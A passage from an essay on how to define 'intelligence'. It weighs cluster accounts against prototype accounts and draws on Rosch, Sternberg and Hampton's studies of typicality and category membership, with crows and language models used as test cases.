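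They also forbid clauses that presuppose the thing being defined. Otherwise someone could define "intelligent" as "being an intelligent person, an intelligent animal or an intelligent machine", which is true but uninformative.

A more serious worry is that an "or" may join several different concepts. "A flying mammal or a club for hitting balls" fits everything called a "bat" and nothing else, but it describes two meanings of one word. Hazelwood (2021), in *Practice-centered pluralism and a disjunctive theory of art*, builds a disjunctive definition from rival theories of art, such as those based on its function and on its history. He compares "art" with "species", which biologists define in several legitimate ways. Magnus and Mag Uidhir, in *Art concept pluralism undermines the definitional project*, accept the comparison but deny that it supports a disjunctive definition. Their objection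 matters for intelligence too. If Rosenbloom is right that researchers are defining three different things, one long list of criteria would hide a disagreement they ought to have openly.

### Born on a Thursday

Aaron Meskin found a technical fault in Gaut's account. If we add "made on a Thursday" to the ten criteria for art, all four of Gaut's conditions still hold. Anything that meets all eleven criteria is art, some smaller sets are still enough, being made on a Thursday isn't necessary, and every artwork meets at least one of the eleven. Gaut's account therefore implies that being made on a Thursday counts towards being art.

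Meskin himself suggested a repair based on J. L. Mackie's theory of causes. When an arsonist burns down a house, striking the match isn't enough to start a fire, since there must also be oxygen. It isn't necessary either, since a short circuit could have started one. But the match is a necessary part of one set of conditions that is enough. Similarly, a criterion must belong to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient without it. Thursday fails this test because removing it from a sufficient set always leaves a sufficient set.

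Meskin doubted that this would save the account. Among other things, he worried that anything a genuine criterion requires would become a criterion too. If being a skilful artefact counts towards being art, then so does simply being an artefact. Longworth and Scarantino accept this result, and think it looks odd only because the phrase "counting towards" is misleading. In their view, being an artefact is part of what makes something art, even though it doesn't help to tell an artwork from a teapot. That seems a fair answer for a definition, but it would be a bad guide to scoring intelligence. A program that converses must have some means of producing words, such as a screen, and it shouldn't get an extra point for that.

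A threshold rule exposes irrelevant criteria more quickly. If being born on a Thursday earned a point, an animal that met five real criteria, one short of the threshold, would be intelligent if born on a Thursday but not if born on a Friday. Anyone compiling a list can test each criterion by looking for two cases that differ only on that criterion and asking whether the difference could ever change the verdict. Meskin pointed out that such tests are difficult, and Longworth and Scarantino agree that the results are always tentative.

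### Adding criteria to save the account

Gaut says that if a clear counterexample turns up, we should change the list of criteria and keep the cluster form. Thomas Adajian objects that this policy undermines the case against classical definitions, since their defenders could also revise the content and keep the form. He has a point, because cluster theorists can't count every failed definition as evidence against the classical form while blaming every failure of their own on the list.

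Even under Gaut's policy, a classical definition that fits all the clear cases would refute the form of the account. A particular list with a particular threshold is easy to refute, because a clearly intelligent person who met only four of the ten criteria above would be a counterexample.

Adding a criterion to admit one case also changes which other cases qualify. Suppose a brilliant composer meets only five of ten criteria when six are required, and a defender adds "creates original work" to raise the score to six. With eleven criteria and the same threshold, half of all possible combinations qualify, up from 38 per cent, and two intelligent systems may now share only one criterion. The new list will probably include some things that nobody wanted to count as intelligent. Raising the threshold to seven would exclude many of them, but it would also exclude the composer again, along with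 every system that met exactly six of the original ten and doesn't create original work. To judge a hard case fairly, a person should therefore fix the list beforehand and, after any change, recheck the cases that it used to classify correctly.

There may also be no single list of criteria. Fokt argues in *The cluster account of art* that people now seem to use different clusters for art from different periods. Allowing for this might save the account, but could make it too complicated to use. People may also vary their criteria for intelligence depending on what they are judging. For example, they are impressed when a toddler puts a square peg in a square hole, but not when a factory robot does it.

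### Why these criteria belong together

Even a list that gets every case right can look arbitrary. Fokt says there is "no great theory" behind Gaut's selection. Gaut chose properties that ordinary judgement already counts towards calling something art. Calling "intelligent" a cluster concept is a claim about the rule for using the word. Whether a common cause holds the features of intelligence together, as Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, thought a hidden nature explains the features of lemons, is a separate question about the world.

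*Cluster Concepts* (2010), a post on a philosophy blog, suggests that clusters of criteria are for recognising things. A doctor can identify measles from enough of its symptoms, but the virus is what makes it measles. If reasoning and learning are only symptoms of intelligence, then a system could show most of them and still lack it. The argument is less convincing for reasoning than for a rash, because a person can understand what measles is without knowing about the rash, but someone who thought that intelligence had nothing to do with reasoning would not have understood the word.

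Kingsbury and McKeown-Green, in *Definitions*, offer a way to decide when an untidy list is acceptable as a definition. They invent the word "parsket" for anything that is either a parsnip or a basket. The definition is accurate, but nobody has a reason to put parsnips and baskets in one category. "Jazz" may need an equally untidy definition, but they see no fault in that, because musicians, journalists and audiences gradually built up the category and a definition of jazz has to follow what those groups did.

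Scientists expect the members of a category in a scientific theory to be alike. Physicists group electrons together because one electron behaves much like any other in the ways that matter to physics. A definition that things can meet in many different ways gives less assurance that they are alike, so a scientist needs some further reason to use the category.

"Intelligent" was an everyday word, used by parents and dog owners, long before psychologists tried to explain anything with it. It now has both uses, and Kingsbury and McKeown-Green admit that in many such cases it is unclear which standard applies. They also think that some everyday categories have a unifying feature, usually a function. A chair, roughly, is for sitting on, and a list of chair designs would miss this. They put mental states in the same group as chairs, which counts against a cluster account of intelligence if intelligence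 belongs there too. The best-known functional proposal is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, but one objection is that a dim king could have this ability because he is wealthy.

A higher threshold makes "intelligent" a more informative term for scientific use. Kingsbury and McKeown-Green note that a cluster definition can perform almost as well as a classical one when its clauses have most of their conditions in common. With a threshold of six out of ten, two intelligent systems may share as few as two criteria. A threshold of nine guarantees that they share at least eight, but then only 11 of the 1,024 combinations qualify, and both the rescue dog and the legal program are excluded.

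## Prototypes: measuring resemblance to an ideal intelligent person

A prototype account measures how closely something resembles the best example of its category. Unlike a cluster rule, it needs no threshold. Psychologists tested the idea on everyday categories such as furniture and fruit before testing it on intelligence.

### A score for family resemblance

In the early 1970s Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, found that people can reliably rate how well something fits their idea of a category. Psychologists call this fit typicality. Most people think a chair is a better example of furniture than a radio. Rosch and Mervis (1975) tried to explain typicality in *Family Resemblances: Studies in the Internal Structure of Categories*. They suspected that the most typical members of a category are those that share the most features with its other members.

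They chose six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 members of each, from very typical to barely typical. Furniture, for example, ranged from a chair to a telephone. Each of 400 psychology students received six of the 120 words, one per category, and had a minute and a half per word to list the thing's attributes. Two judges then deleted attributes that were clearly false. If students had listed an attribute for one item but missed it for another that obviously had it, the judges credited it to both.

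Each attribute received a weight from 1 to 20, equal to the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes. Rosch and Mervis ranked the items in each category by this score and by typicality ratings from earlier research. The two rankings correlated strongly, from .84 for vegetables to .94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

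The lists also supported Wittgenstein's advice to look for a common feature instead of assuming one. In four of the categories, a single attribute was true of all 20 members, and in the other two there was none. Most of the shared attributes didn't distinguish members from non-members, since "you eat it", for example, is true of every fruit but also of bread.

The typical members had far more in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, and the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and zero. Rosch and Mervis think this explains why people feel sure that a category has a definition even when they can't produce one. When they hear the category's name, they think of its best examples, which are alike. The same could easily happen with intelligence if someone begins by picturing three famous physicists.

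The researchers also showed students pictures of chairs and cars, and counted how many attributes of each pictured item belonged to neighbouring categories, such as sofas and stools or trucks and buses. The more typical the chair or car, the fewer attributes it shared with its neighbours (correlations of −.67 for chairs and −.86 for cars). This fits Kuhn's point that contrasts matter as well as similarities.

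These correlations don't establish that overlap *causes* typicality, because people have known chairs and fruit all their lives. Rosch and Mervis therefore invented some categories, so that everyday familiarity couldn't explain the results. One consisted of the strings JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. A string's score is the sum, over its letters, of the number of strings containing each letter. M occurs in five strings, H in four, P in three, X in two and J in one, so JXPHM scores 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. The two middle strings each score 21, and no letter occurs in all six strings. Students learned to tell these strings, with their letters scrambled, from those of another invented category. They made an average of 2.8 errors on the two middle strings and 5.5 on the two outermost ones. After practice they still recognised the middle strings faster, and they ranked them as the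 best examples.

We can calculate the same score for the crow, the mathematician, the language model and the chess program compared earlier on five features. Three of the four learn, three solve formal problems, and two have each of the other three features. The crow and the chess program therefore score 5, while the mathematician and the language model tie on 10. If we add a dog that learns and solves practical problems with its body, the mathematician leads the language model by 12 to 11. If we add a pocket calculator instead, the language model leads by 12 to 11.

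The score therefore depends on which things someone has already put in the category. This was harmless for fruit, since few people dispute that apples belong, but it is a serious problem for intelligence, where people often disagree about what belongs. Typicality is also different from membership.

### Neisser's intelligent person

Ulric Neisser applied Rosch's work to intelligence in his 1979 essay "The Concept of Intelligence". Buckley, Hyland and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Prototypical Definitions of Intelligent Engineers*, quote his description of a prototype as "that instance (if there is one) which displays all the typical properties". In Neisser's view, people call someone intelligent to the extent that the person resembles an imagined intelligent person with all of those properties.

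The words "if there is one" allow for the possibility that no one person has ever reasoned superbly, spoken beautifully, understood everyone they met and known the limits of their own knowledge. People can still use such a person as a standard, just as they can judge how straight a line is without having seen a perfectly straight one.

Rosch and Mervis's family-resemblance score compares each item with all the other members of its category, whereas Neisser compared each person with one imagined, ideally intelligent person. This ideal person is far from ordinary, unlike the most typical chair, which is fairly ordinary, so comparing people with the ideal can give different results from comparing them with an average.

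### Asking people at a library, a supermarket and a station

Robert Sternberg, Conway, Ketron and Bernstein studied what this imagined person is like. They published the results in 1981, following the technical report *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980). They asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours characteristic of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. Experts on intelligence and a new group of laypeople then rated the behaviours, including how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person.

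The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items together when their ratings tend to rise and fall together. Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, summarises the three groups, or factors, that they found in the laypeople's ratings:

- Practical problem solving, which includes reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem.
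- Verbal ability, which includes speaking clearly and conversing well.
- Social competence, which includes accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes and taking an interest in the world at large.

The experts' factors were verbal intelligence, problem-solving ability and practical intelligence. Sternberg calls them similar to the laypeople's factors, which seems fair for the first two. But laypeople counted admitting a mistake as part of intelligence, and most intelligence tests don't measure that.

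The laypeople also described their own behaviour and took the Henmon-Nelson, a verbal IQ test. The closer their self-descriptions were to the ideal, the higher they tended to score. The correlation was .52, so resemblance to the ideal accounts statistically for about 27 per cent (.52 squared) of the variation in test scores. That is a substantial link for a questionnaire with no problems to solve, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

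### Resemblance as a correlation

Four years later Sternberg repeated the exercise for intelligence, creativity and wisdom. He asked professors and local adults to list behaviours, which produced 156 items for the laypeople's questionnaire. Thirty laypeople rated how characteristic each item was of an ideally intelligent person, from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic) to 9 (extremely characteristic). Their average ratings formed the prototype.

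In a later experiment, 30 adults from the New Haven area rated themselves on the items that best reflected what the whole questionnaire measured. Sternberg used the correlation between each person's ratings and the prototype as that person's resemblance score. He then compared these scores with results on standard tests. They correlated at .48 with the Cattell test, a nonverbal intelligence test, and at .54 with a test of finding simple shapes hidden in complicated ones. The correlations with two tests of social skill were .43 and close to zero (−.06).

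With only thirty people in the sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval around .48 runs from about .14 to .72, so the true relationship could be weak or strong. The earlier figure of .52 gives some reassurance, because it came from different people and a different test.

Another explanation is that people who do well on tests may be better at guessing how an intelligent person would answer the questionnaire. If high scorers had simply presented themselves as admirable in every way, their resemblance to the ideal *wise* person should have gone up too, but it had no correlation with the Cattell test (−.01). They might still have guessed which behaviours people associate with intelligence in particular. Ratings by friends or colleagues would be a better check.

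### Shape and height

A correlation measures whether two profiles rise and fall together, regardless of how high either one is. For example, suppose the questionnaire has only four items (reasons clearly, has a good vocabulary, listens to all sides and admits mistakes) and the ideal person's ratings on them are 9, 8, 7 and 5.

To calculate a correlation, we first subtract each profile's average from its scores. The ideal averages 7.25, which leaves +1.75, +0.75, −0.25 and −2.25. Someone with the profile (8, 7, 6, 4) averages 6.25, and subtracting that leaves the same four numbers. So does subtracting 3.25 from the much lower profile (5, 4, 3, 1). Both people therefore have a correlation of 1 with the ideal. The profile (3, 2.5, 2, 1) also has a correlation of 1, even though the differences between its scores are half as large.

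An alternative is to measure distance from the ideal. We take the difference on each item, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The first person is one point below the ideal on all four items, so the distance is √4 = 2. The second is four points below on each, so the distance is √64 = 8. A third option is to add up only the shortfalls, ignoring items on which a person equals or exceeds the ideal. The table adds two more people, C and D.

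| Person | Profile | Correlation with ideal | Distance from ideal | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7, 6, 4 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 16 |
| C | 9, 9, 9, 8 | 0.88 | 3.7 | 0 |
| D | 4, 5, 6, 8 | −1.00 | 6.6 | 9 |

B resembles the ideal more than D does when measured by correlation, but less when measured by distance. B's strengths come in the same order as the ideal person's but are all much weaker, so B has a perfect correlation with the ideal and the greatest distance from it of the four. D is a poor reasoner who readily admits mistakes, which gives the worst possible correlation, but D is still closer to the ideal than B.

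C equals or exceeds the ideal on every item, so C ranks first on total shortfall, but C ranks behind A on both correlation and distance. C loses points mainly for admitting mistakes more often than the ideal person does. That is a strange reason to call someone less intelligent, unless the ideal is a target that people can overshoot. A 5 is the midpoint of Sternberg's scale and means that a behaviour is neither characteristic nor uncharacteristic of the ideal person, so it doesn't suggest that doing it more often is a fault.

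Correlation is a reasonable choice for self-report questionnaires. A modest person may give themselves 5 where a boastful one with the same abilities gives themselves 8, and correlation removes that difference. Correlation is a bad choice when an examiner has measured everyone on the same scale, because the overall level of the scores then contains most of the information. A six-year-old who reasons a little better than she talks, and talks a little better than she listens, could correlate perfectly with the ideal even if all her scores were low. Anyone who reports a resemblance score should therefore say which measure produced it.

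### Fifty-four letters of recommendation

Sternberg also tested whether people use the prototype when they judge others. He wrote 54 short letters of recommendation for imaginary people. Each letter was made up of four to six behaviours from the lists. Gerald, for example, could grasp complex situations and was good at solving problems. Doris thought quickly, questioned society's norms and was totally absorbed in study. Forty adults from the New Haven area read the letters and rated each person's intelligence from 1 to 9.

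Sternberg predicted these ratings by averaging the numbers that the earlier group had given to the behaviours in each letter. The correlation between predicted and observed ratings of intelligence was .89. Each letter had a man's name for some readers and a woman's for others, and the average rating was the same to the nearest tenth of a point.

This is good evidence that people combine several features in a regular way when they judge intelligence, but weaker evidence that they do so by imagining an ideal person. A weighted cluster account would predict the same result, because a reader with only a list of criteria and a rough sense of how much each one counts would give much the same ratings. The method may also assume its own conclusion, since asking people to describe "an ideally intelligent person" presupposes that they have such an ideal. *An Historical Causal-Chain Theory of Conceptions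 of Intelligence* (2023) raises a more general worry, that every conception of intelligence presupposes a theory of meaning which limits the form it can take.

Averaging can make a favourable detail lower a candidate's predicted rating, which could help to separate the prototype and cluster accounts. Suppose a letter mentions two behaviours rated 8, which gives a prediction of 8. If the writer adds a third behaviour rated 6, the prediction drops to 7.3, even though that behaviour is mildly intelligent. Under a cluster rule, meeting another criterion can never count against the candidate. People do sometimes react as the average predicts, which is why faint praise can damage an application. Sternberg used averages only because the letters differed in length. An experimenter could test which rule readers follow by adding one mildly favourable sentence to half the copies of a letter.

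The readers also had trouble telling intelligence from wisdom. Their ratings of the two correlated at .94, and resemblance to the ideal wise person predicted the intelligence ratings nearly as well as resemblance to the ideal intelligent person did. They distinguished creativity more easily. Perhaps ordinary people think of intelligence and wisdom as closely related, or perhaps a five-sentence letter mostly leaves a general impression of a sensible person, and readers base both ratings on that impression.

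### Whose ideal it is

Sternberg acknowledges that his study did not examine how people's ideas of intelligence change over a lifetime, and that it covered only one culture at one moment in history. The samples were also narrow. In the first stage, only 17 per cent of the professors he wrote to returned the form, and the laypeople were 17 New Haven residents who had answered a newspaper advertisement.

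A prototype made by averaging may also match no individual rater's ideal. If half the raters give verbal ability a 9 and social competence a 3, and the other half do the reverse, the average ideal has a 6 on both. The article *Theories of Creativity in Music* raises this kind of problem for Sternberg's results, which describe a group and could hide individual theories that contradict each other.

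Sternberg's figures suggest that this is a real possibility. He reports a reliability of .93 for the laypeople's ratings of intelligence and takes this as considerable agreement. But that figure describes the group's average ratings, which are much more stable than any one person's. By the standard formula (Spearman–Brown), we would expect a reliability of .93 with 30 raters if any two people's ratings correlated at between about .3 and .5, depending on exactly how he calculated it. Two such people would agree on the general picture but disagree about many details.

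People's ideals also depend on the kind of person they have in mind. Sternberg asked professors to describe an ideally intelligent person in their own field. The philosophers emphasised finding subtle mistakes in arguments and inventing counterexamples, while the physicists emphasised precise mathematical thinking. Buckley and colleagues asked engineering students in Ireland and Sweden about intelligent engineers and found seven factors, including conscientiousness and drive. Neither was among the three lay factors of 1981, and many people would call them virtues of character.

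Newer US evidence has a different emphasis again. In *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023) asked 402 adults, nearly all in their late teens or twenties, what being intelligent meant to them. Participants mentioned problem solving but emphasised knowledge more. This doesn't prove that the American ideal has changed since 1981, because answering an open question is a different task from rating a long list of behaviours, but it suggests that someone who needs an up-to-date prototype should collect one instead of borrowing Sternberg's.

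### Prototypes in other cultures

The differences between cultures can be larger. In a 1974 study of how people in Uganda thought about intelligence, Mallory Wober found that the Baganda tended to associate it with mental order, while the Batoro associated it with some mental turmoil. Sternberg cites Wober's work as evidence that the agreement he found among Americans does not extend to other cultures.

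"Thinks quickly" was one of the leading items on Sternberg's American list, but Sternberg and Kaufman (1998) report in *Human Abilities* that many cultures don't share this emphasis on speed. Some are suspicious of work done very quickly and care more about depth. Sternberg and Kaufman also describe Yang and Sternberg's (1997) review of Chinese philosophical ideas about intelligence. In the Confucian tradition, an intelligent person is benevolent, does what is right, and puts a great deal of effort into learning. Western ideas of intelligence also include this effort in learning.

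In a second study from the same year, Yang and Sternberg asked people in Taiwan about intelligence. *On Human Intelligence* reports that they found five factors: a general cognitive factor much like the one that Western tests measure, understanding other people, understanding oneself, intellectual self-assertion (roughly, showing one's intelligence) and intellectual self-effacement (roughly, hiding it out of modesty). But a 1994 study of Chinese conceptions, by a different Chen from the one cited earlier, found only three: nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory. These two results differ from each other about as much as either differs from the American one, so it would be a mistake to speak of a single Chinese prototype. The studies used different methods and may have reached different groups of people.

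Suppose one community's ideal intelligent person scores 9 for quickness and 3 for benevolence, and another's scores 3 and 9. Someone who scores 8 and 4 is 1.4 points from the first ideal and 7.1 from the second. The two communities could agree on every fact about this person and still disagree about how intelligent they are.

The choice of test matters for the same reason. *Academic and Practical Intelligence* (2004) describes research in Yup'ik communities in Alaska, where young people were rated on traits that the communities value. Everyday knowledge helped predict those ratings, and predicted them better for adolescents in rural communities than for those in a semi-urban one. A school test that left out such knowledge would have failed to measure something that their neighbours noticed.

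A prototype describes how people use a word, so differences between communities' prototypes don't show that one community is right about intelligence and another wrong. Sternberg distinguishes such "implicit theories", which he tests against what people have in mind, from "explicit theories", which have to explain how people perform. He accepts that a popular idea of intelligence could be mistaken, too narrow or too broad. Translation can also make communities seem to disagree when they don't. If a word in another language covers both cleverness and kindness, the people who use it may be talking about something other than what English speakers call intelligence.

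### Judging things that are not persons

Neisser's category was "intelligent *person*", and Sternberg's participants rated only people, real or imaginary. Neither researcher tested whether their prototype also applies to a crow or a language model.

The first difficulty is that some items don't apply. The American list includes reading a lot, which a crow can't do, and being inquisitive at an early age, which is hard to interpret for a language model. A judge has to decide whether to give such items the lowest score or leave them out, and the decision can change the result. Take the four-item ideal of 9, 8, 7 and 5 again, and suppose a crow earns a 6 for reasoning and a generous 5 for considering all sides of a problem. If we leave out vocabulary and admitting mistakes, the crow's average difference from the ideal is 2.5 points. If we give it a 1 on both, the average difference is 4. The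 correlation falls from 1 to .58, but the 1 is meaningless because two-item profiles always correlate at 1 or −1, unless one of them has the same score on both items.

A behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in people without being good evidence of it elsewhere. In one of his experiments, Sternberg had 40 Yale students sort behaviours by which were likely to occur together in a person. People with large vocabularies often reason clearly, so someone's use of unusual words is some evidence of how well they think. A dictionary contains more words than any of us knows, but it doesn't reason at all. Language models do much more than dictionaries, but we still can't assume that their abilities occur together as ours do. It is safer to test each ability separately than to infer one from another. This matters less for an item like "reasons clearly", which most people would count as part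 of intelligence in anything.

It is also unclear whether people would apply the same standard if they knew they were judging a machine. Everything in Gerald's letter could be true of a computer program. An experimenter could give half the readers the letter as it stands and tell the rest that Gerald is a program, much as Sternberg varied men's and women's names. If the ratings differed, the readers would be using something besides the listed behaviours, and the experimenter could ask them what it was.

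A judge could avoid some of these problems by using a separate prototype for each kind of thing. People already do this when they call a dog intelligent, since they don't judge it by its vocabulary. Trewavas reports that Alfred Binet, famous for his tests for schoolchildren, also wrote a short work on single-celled organisms and concluded that they were intelligent. He almost certainly didn't mean that they resembled an ideal person. But scores based on different prototypes can't be compared directly. A sheepdog may be closer to the ideal dog than its owner is to the ideal person without being more intelligent than its owner.

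## Whether typicality measures membership

The studies of Neisser's idea used ratings of how well something fits an ideal. These ratings may not measure degrees of membership. If they did, a chair would be furniture to a higher degree than a radio. Osherson and Smith (1997) argued that a penguin is a much less typical bird than a robin but is no less a bird. Researchers had made the same point earlier in an experiment with numbers.

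### Better and worse odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated two of Rosch's experiments. They kept four everyday categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and added four that seem to have definitions: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. If graded ratings indicated that a category has no definition, the added categories should not have produced them.

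In the first experiment, people rated how good an example of its category each item was, and they gave graded answers for both kinds of category. Educated adults will say that 400 is a better even number than 798, although both meet the definition equally well. In the second experiment, people were quicker to confirm that an item belonged to its category when it was a better example, again for both kinds of category.

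The third experiment tested whether the earlier participants' ratings reflected a mistaken belief that some numbers are odder than others. The researchers asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. These participants said it was not for categories like odd number, but then still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

The argument from typicality to graded membership depends on people rating members unequally only when membership comes in degrees. But people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though a whole number is either odd or not. They might therefore give graded ratings for "fruit" whether or not membership in it is graded, so the ratings can't settle the question. As Hampton reports in *Concepts as Prototypes*, Rosch herself had warned in 1978 that finding typicality effects is different from showing that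 people store concepts as prototypes.

Armstrong and her colleagues suggested that people may have both a core concept and a separate procedure for identifying examples. For example, white hair and a rocking chair help people to spot a grandmother, but a woman is a grandmother because she is the mother of a parent. If "intelligent" works like this, a large vocabulary might help people to spot an intelligent person without being what makes that person intelligent. But the researchers did not think that every word has a definition at its core, and they also argued that lists of features are too simple to describe mental categories in general.

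### Asking about membership directly

Asking people directly whether something belongs to a category is a better test of membership than asking how typical it is. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first thing belonged to the category. The same students answered again in a second session, and 24 others rated how typical each item was. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and changed their own answers to these as much as 25 per cent of the time, whereas people who understand odd numbers don't waver like this over whether 447 is odd.

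Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998) reanalysed 482 of these pairs, from 17 categories. An item's average typicality correlated at .89 with the proportion of people who put it in the category. Easy cases could have inflated this figure, so Hampton also looked at the 324 items accepted by between 5 and 95 per cent of people. After he adjusted for differences between categories, the correlation between predicted and actual acceptance was still .85, which accounts for about 72 per cent of the variation.

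Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, explains both this result and the penguin with a threshold model. Typicality and membership both depend on similarity to the prototype, but membership stops rising once an item is similar enough. One version of his model can be illustrated with a similarity scale from 0 to 10 and a borderline region from 3 to 7. If S is an item's similarity, its degree of membership is

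- 0 up to S = 3
- 2 × ((S − 3) / 4)² from 3 to 5
- 1 − 2 × ((7 − S) / 4)² from 5 to 7
- 1 from 7 upwards.

An item at 4 therefore belongs to degree 0.125, one at 5 to degree 0.5 and one at 6 to degree 0.875. A penguin at 7.5 and a robin at 9.5 both belong fully, although the robin is more typical. Hampton compares this to a teacher who uses the same marks to decide who passes and to rank those who pass. He accepts that prototype theory doesn't cover concepts with explicit definitions, so the model isn't meant for odd numbers.

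Even among everyday categories, typicality was a poor guide to membership for 36 of the 482 items. People accepted whales as fish less often than the typicality ratings predicted, and tomatoes as fruit more often. Hampton's follow-up with 20 students suggested several reasons. Unfamiliar things got low typicality ratings even when people accepted them as members, and things merely associated with a category, such as orange juice with fruit, got high ones. Appearance also seemed to matter more for typicality than for membership, at least with plants and animals. This last difference matters when judging a fluent chatbot, which might resemble an intelligent person without being intelligent, much as a whale resembles a fish.

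Disagreement about membership is better evidence of borderline cases than typicality ratings are, but it doesn't show that membership comes in degrees. Suppose 60 per cent of people say that chess is a sport. As Hampton points out, each person might be unsure and say yes six times in ten, or 60 per cent might firmly believe it and the rest firmly deny it. Neither possibility requires chess to be a sport to degree 0.6. McCloskey and Glucksberg's results suggest a mixture of the two, because people contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted each other.

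Hampton, Dubois and Yeh tested whether people disagree about how to classify things only because they haven't been told what the classification is for. They asked people to classify things for either a technical or a practical purpose. The technical purpose did not make the answers any more all-or-none. Only one condition, which also implied a particular situation, changed the answers significantly. A head teacher who wants colleagues to agree on whether a language model is intelligent enough to tutor should therefore describe the classroom as well as the purpose, though they may still disagree.

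### What is missing for intelligence

People have rated how characteristic various behaviours are of an ideally intelligent person, and how intelligent the people described in Sternberg's letters were. The letter ratings concern how much intelligence someone has, which is different from both typicality and membership.

Those studies did not include the test that McCloskey and Glucksberg used, and Hampton's 17 categories were things like furniture, fish and sport. To test intelligence as a category, a researcher could ask one group whether a crow, a chess program, a newborn baby and a language model are intelligent, yes or no, and repeat the question a few weeks later. A second group would rate how good an example of an intelligent thing each one is. If the threshold model holds for intelligence, people should change their answers most often for items of middling typicality. If people disagreed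 about the language model but each gave the same answer both times, that would suggest that they apply different standards more than that they share a standard on which it is a borderline case.

"Intelligent" may also differ from "furniture" in having, like "tall", an ideal that people can always move closer to. Hampton thinks such words fit his model if distance along a scale replaces similarity to the average member. But people need a context to apply these words, because a big ant is smaller than a small elephant, and a dog's intelligence is judged by a different standard from its owner's.

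Osherson and Smith asked what it could mean to belong to a category to degree 0.85 rather than 0.91. Hampton replied that people could have asked the same about temperature before there were thermometers, or about being "intelligent to degree 110" before there were intelligence tests. The reply works for temperature, but the comparison with intelligence tests is less helpful, because an IQ of 110 describes how well someone did compared with other people, not how fully they belong to the category of intelligent people.

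### Pet fish and general intelligence

In 1981 Osherson and Smith had raised another problem, about how prototypes combine. A guppy is not a typical pet or a typical fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. In fuzzy logic, a system that allows degrees of truth, a thing's degree of membership in a combined category is the lower of its degrees of membership in the two separate categories. If typicality were degree of membership, a guppy that scored 0.4 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish would score only 0.4 as a pet fish.

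Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore drew the more general conclusion that concepts can't be prototypes. They thought people can understand phrases they have never heard before only because the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words and how they are arranged. But nobody could work out the prototype of a pet fish from a typical pet, such as a dog, and a typical fish, such as a cod.

Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee (1995) distinguish typicality from membership. For them, a guppy is fully a pet and fully a fish, so it is fully a pet fish, however typical it is of each. They measure a borderline case's membership by the share of acceptable category boundaries that would include it. Hampton objects that this requires an order among the borderline cases. People are readier to call a tomato a fruit than to call an olive one, and he thinks only similarity can explain why.

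Hampton replies to Fodor and Lepore that people don't combine everyday concepts so strictly. *Compositionality and Concepts* (Hampton 2017) describes an experiment in which 36 people judged whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later they judged which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". They accepted 54 per cent of the activities they had earlier called sports but not games, and 25 per cent of those they had called games but not sports. They made the opposite mistake, rejecting an activity they had put in both categories, only 11 per cent of the time.

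Chater, Lyon and Myers criticised the rating scale in Hampton's original experiments because it measured typicality and membership together, so each could distort the other. Hampton replies that his analysis used only the yes-or-no part of the participants' answers, and that the effect also appears when different people make each judgement. Fodor and Lepore could still call these answers errors in reasoning, which a theory of meaning doesn't have to reproduce. That objection is fair for a theory of what the phrase means, but not for predicting how people will use it.

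Hampton thinks that people pool the features of both concepts and accept whatever has enough of them. Someone judging "general intelligence" should avoid this, because meeting every criterion for one concept can make up for falling short on the other. Suppose that intelligence has three criteria (reasoning, learning and planning), that generality also has three (working in many fields, coping with unfamiliar tasks, and applying what was learned in one field to another), and that each concept requires two of its three. A medical program that reasons, learns, plans and copes with unfamiliar cases, but only in medicine, meets four of the six criteria. If the pooled threshold is four, the program counts as having general intelligence even though it doesn't count as general. Applying the two thresholds separately would exclude it.

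Combined concepts can also have features that neither part has. When people described pets that are birds, they mentioned living in cages and talking, which they had not listed for pets or for birds. To learn what people mean by "general intelligence", researchers should therefore ask about that phrase instead of combining a list of features for "general" with one for "intelligence".

### From the concept to the thing

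Neisser went beyond how people use the word and concluded that intelligence is not a quality inside a person. In *Myths, Countermyths, and Truths About Intelligence*, Sternberg (1996) says Neisser viewed intelligence as a cultural invention that exists only as a prototype of what a culture values.

Even if people sort things by a prototype, the category itself may be sharply defined. People recognised gold by its colour, weight and softness for thousands of years before anyone knew that every gold atom has 79 protons. Their concept of gold may well have been a prototype, but gold atoms had 79 protons all along. Hampton credits Fodor with the general point that a person can have a prototype in mind for something that is sharply defined in the world.

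Other categories have no such nature. "Fish" covers several groups of animals that don't make up a single biological kind, and Hampton says the category has no role in biological theory. People could have the same kind of prototype for fish as for gold, so they had to study the fish and the gold themselves to find this difference.

Neisser also needs the premise that being intelligent is only a matter of resembling the prototype. This kind of premise is plausible for some words, such as "weed". A plant is a weed if gardeners don't want it where it is, so botanists won't discover that the dandelions in a lawn were never weeds. For intelligence, Neisser could defend the premise by arguing either that people don't use the word for a hidden nature or that there is no such nature for it to refer to.

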